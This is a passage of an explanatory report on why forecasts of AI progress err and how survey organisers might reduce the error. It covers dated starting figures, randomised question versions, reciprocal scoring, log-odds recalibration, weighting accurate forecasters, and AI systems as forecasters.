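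Inflation tends to return to a target, so forecasters who expect a return to normal are often right. Benchmark scores have no normal level to return to, only a maximum, and time horizons have no maximum either. A forecaster used to economic data might reasonably expect a burst of rapid progress to fade. This habit could explain the slowdown that forecasters expect better than anchoring on the current score does. Nobody has tested this on AI forecasters, but a survey could include a question about what pace they consider normal.

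The lack of reversals also makes it hard to tell slow updating from a constant tendency to forecast too low. Economists can distinguish the two for inflation because it both rises and falls, but AI scores and revenue have mostly gone up. If every forecast rises by 10 points between surveys and every outcome is 10 points above the revised forecast, the cause could be slow updating, with a slope of 1 and a constant of zero, or a fixed tendency to forecast 10 points too low, with a slope of zero and a constant of 10. Researchers could tell the two apart only if the revisions varied a good deal in size, or if AI progress slowed and forecasters began revising downwards.

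## How can surveys be designed or adjusted to reduce the error?

Survey organisers can change the questions or correct the answers afterwards. Changing the questions helps only if the change addresses the cause of the error. For example, giving respondents a more recent starting figure helps those who worked from an old one, but not those who saw the latest figure and expected progress to slow. Organisers can correct answers without knowing the cause, but they then have to assume that the next error will resemble past ones.

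### Better information beside the question

Outdated figures are probably the easiest cause of error to remove. Organisers usually print one recent value beside a question, but they could print the last four or five, with the date of each, who measured it, and whether a benchmark score came from one attempt or the best of several. AI Digest's respondents would then have seen that the revenue figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024.

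Giving respondents a correct starting figure might have halved the error on Cybench and removed up to 40% of the error on revenue. These are guesses about how respondents would have reacted, because no randomised test on AI questions seems to have compared showing a dated history with showing a single value. The main drawback is the staff time needed to check every figure on the day the survey opens and again while it runs.

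Showing respondents past benchmark scores can also influence their forecasts. Plotting the scores in percentage points encourages respondents to extend a straight line, while extending the trend on a log-odds plot would have given a forecast far too high for FrontierMath in 2025. Surveys can instead list the scores as plain numbers and let respondents choose how to extrapolate.

If organisers suspect that respondents underestimate the pace of progress, they can give a randomly chosen half more information about the trend, such as growth rates over several periods. Economists have shown that giving people facts like these changes their inflation forecasts. The nearest thing to such an experiment for AI came when OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, after which the FrontierMath forecasts were too high. Information that changes forecasts doesn't always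 improve them, so organisers should keep the two halves separate and compare their errors once the outcomes are known. Answers from the half without the extra information can also still be compared with earlier rounds.

Language models offer a cleaner test because researchers can control the information they receive. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, models forecast 500 randomly selected scientific advances, either unaided or with a web search limited to material from before a cutoff date. The extra information consistently improved their forecasts, but large errors remained. If people respond similarly, giving them trend information will at best correct part of the error.

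### Random versions of the same question

Organisers can also randomise the format, as AI Impacts does when it asks half of its respondents for years and half for probabilities. Randomising doesn't remove the effect of wording, but it lets organisers measure it and report a range instead of a single date that depends on the wording they chose. Averaging the answers from the two versions helps only if they err in opposite directions.

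Comparing two halves of a panel is less precise than averaging the whole panel. Suppose individual forecasts of a benchmark score typically scatter by 20 points around their average. With 300 experts, the uncertainty of the average is about 1.2 points, but the uncertainty of the difference between the two halves is 2.3 points. With LEAP's 60 superforecasters, the uncertainty of the difference is 5.2 points, so the organisers could easily miss an effect of less than ten points.

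Randomising the printed starting values would be especially useful because it would show how much they affect forecasts. For example, if each extra point in the starting value raises forecasts by 0.6 points, and the organisers later find that a printed record was 10 points too low, as on Cybench, they can add 6 points to the forecasts instead of guessing the correction.

### Whole distributions and repeated questions

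A single number can hide what a forecaster believes. Suppose someone thinks a score has a 40% chance of stalling at 20% and a 60% chance of reaching 70%. Their mean forecast is 50% and their median is 70%. If they can give only one number, they may give 50%, which will look 20 points too low if the score reaches 70%, even though they thought that result was more likely.

Asking for the whole distribution avoids this confusion. It would also show whether a superforecaster in the XPT who gave a low probability to the actual MATH score had expected a lower or higher one. The drawback is that it takes respondents more effort. Fewer than 150 of AI Digest's 421 respondents gave a usable range for any one benchmark, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The answer options also need testing, because people treat printed ranges as hints.

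To find out whether people update too slowly, organisers have to ask the same people about the same date more than once. LEAP is well placed to do this because it will run for three years, according to a summary under *Introducing LEAP*. Asking the same people again also avoids a problem with ESPAI, where different researchers answer each round, so a change in the median can come from a change in who replied.

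Regular respondents may also be better forecasters. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed experts about American democracy since 2017. Little found in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* that experts who had completed ten or more rounds were more accurate than those who had completed one or two. They may have learned from practice, or better forecasters may have been more willing to keep answering. Finding out which requires keeping the same panel members for years, and what they forecast can change in the meantime, as the FrontierMath benchmark did when Epoch AI corrected its math problems.

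### Linking near questions to distant ones

Forecasts for 2040 or 2100 will resolve too late to correct anyone's views now. Organisers can instead ask how a result in the next year or two would change those forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with ten superforecasters and eight experts chosen for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

They asked whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its methods need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

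| Chance of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers on month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition narrows the gap between the medians from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecast. If AI systems pass such a test, planners will already know which group said it would change its forecast, and by how much. The pilot also suggests which tests are worth building. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, for example, would have given the participants little new information, because many already expected them by 2027.

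It was less useful for forecasts of harm and upheaval. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress became ten times as fast. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the definitions differently.

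The two biosecurity surveys on epidemic risk suggest that people also may not revise their forecasts the way they said they would. Organisers should therefore ask the same people the long-run question again once the result is known.

Conditional questions are also easy to misread as questions about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters might give a higher risk of an AI catastrophe if governments restrict AI, because restrictions are more likely after a frightening accident. To avoid this, Karger and his co-authors tell forecasters to assume that the policy takes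 effect immediately and nothing else changes.

### Scoring people by their peers' answers

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions like these, which won't resolve for decades, if ever. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth should try to do the same.

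However, the method rewards forecasters for skipping research if they expect everyone else to skip it too. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any research, or all give the first figure they find online, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if the others know that one of them always does serious research, and that research tends to lead to the same figure, their best strategy is to match that person by doing the research too.

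Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing from it if no one on the other team has read it. Large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment, using questions whose answers later became known. People scored against their peers were as accurate as people scored against outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. The researchers then used the method to rank 13 policies by how many COVID-19 deaths each would prevent.

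But reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that a whole panel shares. If nearly everyone expects too little AI progress, the few who expect more will earn the largest prizes by hiding their view. Karger and his co-authors propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, on the assumption that such people share no bias, but superforecasters did share a bias on AI benchmarks.

People can also misjudge what their peers think. In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 people how likely it is that computer systems with subjective experience will exist by 2040. Each participant also guessed the median answer of others in the same field.

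| Group | Average guess | Actual median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% | +18 points |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% | +8.5 points |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 33.2% | 35% | +1.8 points |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% | −15.4 points |

There were only seven forecasters, and of the other three differences, only the AI experts' was statistically significant. The 18 AI experts' own median was 50%, but if they had been trying to win a prize for matching their peers, their answers might have averaged 32%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but 32% would have misrepresented what the experts believed.

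Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. Participants may have thought they had insights others lacked. Colleagues may keep quiet about early dates because they sound unprofessional. The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for that.

Asking for both answers separately, as Caviola and Saad did, avoids most of the error. They based participants' pay partly on how well they predicted their peers' answers, and checked whether those who predicted well held different views about digital minds. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend peer-based measures as a supplement to scoring by outcomes, and as a way to judge how informative a question is or how insightful an explanation is.

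### How Bright Line Watch corrects for pessimism

The best-documented correction of a directional bias comes from forecasts about American democracy. Bright Line Watch's experts estimated the chances of 69 clearly bad events whose outcomes were known by the end of 2024, such as political violence over election results killing more than ten people. On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened.

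The error varied with the forecast, so subtracting 23 points from every forecast would have corrected it poorly. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Subtracting these from the total leaves about one that happened among the 13 events in between. To correct the forecasts, Little fitted a flexible curve that converts each median into the rate at which such events occurred. The curve leaves very high forecasts almost unchanged but lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%.

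| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median expert | 0.17 |
| Median expert, adjusted | 0.10 |

Together, taking the median and adjusting it halved the error. However, Little seems to have scored the curve on the same events he used to fit it, which makes it look better than it would on new events. He also had too few forecasts of good or neutral events to tell whether the experts were pessimistic or overestimated the chance of any event. If people overestimate the chance of any dramatic event, a correction learned from disasters should also lower forecasts of AI breakthroughs.

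The group still uses the method. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the adjusted expert forecast gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that autumn. The Metaculus crowd gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%.

### The same idea applied to AI benchmarks

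AI surveys have too few resolved questions for a flexible curve, but a simpler formula needs only two numbers:

new log-odds = spread × old log-odds + shift

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses this function, which researchers have widely used for probabilities. A spread above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which corrects timidity. A positive shift raises every forecast, which corrects under-forecasting. Benchmark scores also run from 0% to 100%, so the function works for them too.

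This example applies a spread of 1 and a shift of 0.5 (which multiplies the odds by about 1.65) to four of AI Digest's median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Median | Adjusted | Outcome | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 73% | 82% | +20 | +9 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71% | 72.6% | +13 | +1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 80.9% | −7 | −11 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | +1 | −12 |

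The adjustment improves two forecasts and worsens the other two. The average absolute error falls only from about 10 points to 8, and no other shift would bring it below 8. On average, the forecasts go from about 7 points too low to about 3 points too high.

A shift of 0.5 is close to what a planner could have estimated from Hypermind's first contest. The contest's forecasts for June 2022 had log-odds errors of +1.94 on MATH, +0.44 on MMLU, +0.12 on actions in videos and −0.18 on altered images, an average of 0.58. But the errors vary so much that the standard error of this average is 0.47, even if the four are independent, so they are only weak evidence that any shift was needed.

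The usual response to such a noisy estimate is to apply only part of it. If the planner had believed beforehand that a shift of about 0.5 in either direction was typical, the best guess after the contest would have been a shift of about 0.3. Applying a shift of 0.3 to the AI Digest medians brings the average signed error below one point. The average absolute error is still about 9 points, because a uniform correction can remove only the part of the error that the medians share.

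### When a past error is a guide to the next one

A correction is more likely to work when the same kind of people answer the same kind of question over a similar period. A shift of 0.5 would have raised Hypermind's own MMLU forecast for 2023 from 72.5% to about 81%, much closer to the result of 86.4%. It would also have raised the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2025 from 31% to 43%, within about two points of the result. Their LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 would have risen from 14% to 21%, still well below the level AI had reached by the end of 2025, which was at least 33% and, according to Todd, 53%. AI Digest's respondents were a different group, and many of them already expected rapid progress.

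Correcting forecasts for past errors also works only if the cause of those errors persists. Forecasters learn from their mistakes, as Todd says he did during 2025, and correcting a forecast that has already been adjusted will overshoot. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking respondents whether they have adjusted for past surprises.

A correction that suits forecasts on one subject may be wrong for another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI's technical progress well have a much worse record on its politics and culture. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, but he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs. Raising all of his forecasts because the technical ones came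 true would have made the political ones worse.

A shift of 0.5 would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction to about 0.6%, while a correction like Bright Line Watch's, based on bad events that mostly didn't happen, would lower the forecast. No AI catastrophe forecast has resolved in a way that could show which correction applies.

### Giving accurate forecasters more weight

Organisers could give more weight to people who have been accurate before, instead of correcting everyone, but this requires a long record. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to reliably tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The XPT has 38 resolved questions, only a few of them about AI, and the AI Digest survey had fewer than a dozen in all.

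With so few questions, the weights can favor optimistic forecasters as much as skilled ones. According to the AI Futures Project, three of its members placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, partly because they correctly expected fast progress on Cybench. They expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Giving them extra weight on every question would have improved the combined forecast for Cybench but probably worsened it for the other two benchmarks.

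Selection works better where there are many questions. Metaculus holds tournaments that compare AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero means that the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means that they did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus found the same pattern in the spring tournament, which had 297 scored questions. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse as they added weaker bots.

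*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests finding good forecasters more quickly by measuring how close their answers are to those of other forecasters. On AI progress, this would have the same flaw as reciprocal scoring, because it would give less weight to the few people who expected the surprises.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, so it must estimate how they would do on newer questions. On Metaculus, which has more recent human forecasts, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second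 quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last two gaps could easily be due to chance.

An AI forecast is a useful check on a survey only if it doesn't repeat what people have already said. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems forecast independently. Its *Not So Fast* points out that an earlier model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

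The larger problem is that AI systems make the same mistake about AI as people do. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). OpenAI's model solved one in September, an error of +0.95. AI systems also predict that scientific advances in general will come later than they do, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. When asked whether particular advances would happen by a given date, all six models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* did worse than a forecaster who always answered no.

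Some of this caution may come from the instructions. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most elections and company filings but bad for benchmark records. Organisers could run the same system with and without such an instruction and see how much its AI forecasts change.

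AI systems are also weaker on conditional questions, which METR's approach depends on. Alexander reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

For now, AI systems may be most useful for checking the facts in a survey. In July 2026, two of them found that a retired vice admiral had filed to run for Congress within six months of leaving active duty. This event was on Bright Line Watch's list, and the Metaculus crowd was still giving it a 7% chance. One of the systems also found a government contract that settled a question the crowd had at 13%. A similar search before the AI Digest survey opened might have turned up the missing 45% score on Cybench and the newer revenue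 figures. But a person still has to check what the systems find. Bright Line Watch also lists four questions on which at least one system's forecast was far more confident than the crowd's, based on evidence the group judged insufficient.
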